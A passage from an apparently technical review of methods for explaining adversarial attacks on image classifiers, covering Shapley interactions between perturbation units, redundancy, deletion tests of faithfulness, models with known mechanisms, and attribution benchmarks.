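| **Interaction** | **−1** | **+0.70** | **−1.70** | **+1** |

The units partly duplicate each other when their effect is measured by the margin, since each adds 3 points alone but only 2 when added second. Their interaction is positive when measured by the loss, because the loss is nearly flat while the model is confident in the true class and steep once the wrong class's score gets close. The second unit added therefore raises the loss more than the first, even though it changes the margin less. The attack also succeeds only with both units, despite their negative interaction in the margin.

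These signs are all correct, but whether the units "cooperate" depends on which score is used. The studies of transfer measured interactions in the margin, while the studies of interaction order used the log-probability of the true class. Their signs couldn't be compared directly even if the players were the same.

### When either of two units is enough

Redundancy makes most simple checks of an explanation unreliable. Suppose an attack succeeds if at least one of two units is present, and let v(S) be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The unit added first raises v by 1 and the other raises it by 0, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Yet restoring the clean pixels of either unit alone doesn't stop the attack, because the other unit is enough.

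Someone who saw only the values of 1/2 might expect the attack to weaken when one unit disappears. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The interaction resolves the conflict. For any game with two players,

$$\text{gain when first} = \phi_i - \tfrac{1}{2}I_{12}, \qquad \text{gain when last} = \phi_i + \tfrac{1}{2}I_{12}$$

which gives 1 and 0 here. The two Shapley values and the interaction together determine the whole two-player game, apart from the value of the empty coalition. With more players, single values and pairwise indices no longer determine everything, and a defender may have to restore a whole set of redundant units before the attack fails.

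Kumar and colleagues use a similar case to argue that additive shares are a poor match for human explanations. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. When both mutations are present, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so the necessary cause ranks first. But these values don't show that the temperature was necessary or that one mutation would have been enough.

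If two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses this to give a machine-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. An explanation of one attack on one network doesn't have to be stable across models. But a general claim such as "attacks on dogs use the head" should be tested on several networks trained from different random starting points, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

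### Tests of faithfulness

The most direct test for an explanation of an attack is to undo the parts it ranks highest. Chen and colleagues' loan experiment was a deletion test of this kind. For a perturbation, it could work as follows:

1. Rank the units by perturbation attribution.
2. Restore them to their clean values one after another, starting with the highest, and record the margin after each step.
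3. Repeat this with units in random order and with units ranked by the size of their change.
4. Run the test in the other direction, adding the highest-ranked units to the clean image first.

If the attribution is useful, the margin should fall faster in step 2 than in either comparison. The random order is essential because many attacks stop just after the model makes an error, so undoing almost any part of the change makes them fail. For instance, most of the C&W attacks failed when Xu and colleagues deleted only the smallest changes. The margin is more informative than success alone for the same reason.

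Ranking units by the size of their change is a reasonable baseline for L2 attacks. In L∞ attacks, nearly all the changes can have the same size, so this ranking is close to random and too easy to beat. Multiplying each unit's change by the gradient at the attacked image would give a stronger baseline, and it needs only one backward pass.

Deletion tests can make a correct attribution appear to fail when two units are redundant, because the margin barely moves until both are gone. Adding either unit alone to the clean image would show that one is enough. Testing predicted interactions also requires restoring units in pairs, since the index describes what happens to one unit when another is missing.

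#### Models with known mechanisms

A deletion test compares rankings but doesn't show what the correct attributions are. To find those, researchers can build a model whose workings they already know. Butler, Feng and Djurić did this for higher-order attributions with their eight-input formula. They also calculated the attributions of the formula itself, as a reference for a perfectly fitted model. Without that reference, it would be unclear whether a wrong attribution came from the fitted model or from the method.

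A researcher could do the same for attacks by writing a small network whose margin depends on the product of two chosen blocks and the larger of two others, attacking it, and checking whether the measures show cooperation in the first pair and redundancy in the second. This test would have revealed the flaw in the group measure, which gives two units a score of 0 if they work only together and no other unit affects them.

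Simple functions can also reveal distortions that are hard to see in images. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) maps the attributions of functions with two inputs. Integrated Gradients produced "shadows", in which a bump in the function near the baseline affected the attributions of distant points behind it. SHAP produced patterns aligned with the axes, because it reveals one feature at a time. The slicing method of Wang, Lin and colleagues approaches an integral along a straight line, so it could have shadows too. But the line from a clean image to an attacked one is short, which leaves less room for them.

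#### Benchmarks and what they have tested

Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful. They also describe a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Their survey therefore proposes a checklist for reporting assumptions, such as the value function and the baseline. This would make the disagreements easier to interpret, but it would not ensure that an attribution is faithful.

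The 2025 tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX measured how well a fitted set of interactions predicts the model's output on new masked inputs. This tests faithfulness directly and can reveal errors that are hard to see in a plausible heat map. But the experiments explained ordinary predictions rather than attacks.

Explanations of attacks have had much less testing. Wang, Lin and colleagues checked whether their maps were stable and whether different maps agreed, but two maps can agree and both be wrong. They also removed whole components from perturbations, but they don't report testing whether an attack fails sooner when the highest-ranked pixels are restored than when random pixels are.

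Wang and Jia knew which words the attacker had replaced, which gave them something closer to a known answer. But an attribution can miss those words and still describe the model correctly, because an unaltered word can become decisive after the attack.

*CAMERAS* (2021) used adversarial attacks to test saliency maps. It argues that a good map should mark as important the pixels where an adversarial perturbation has the most effect. When it confined projected gradient descent to the regions its own maps ranked highest, the attack was much less visible and fooled the network just as often. This supports using the maps as a guide to where an attack can work. But confining a perturbation to any small region would make it less visible, so the test needs random regions of the same size as a control. The premise also fails in the invented cat model, where the ear and the background had equal input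 attributions but the ear was much easier to attack.
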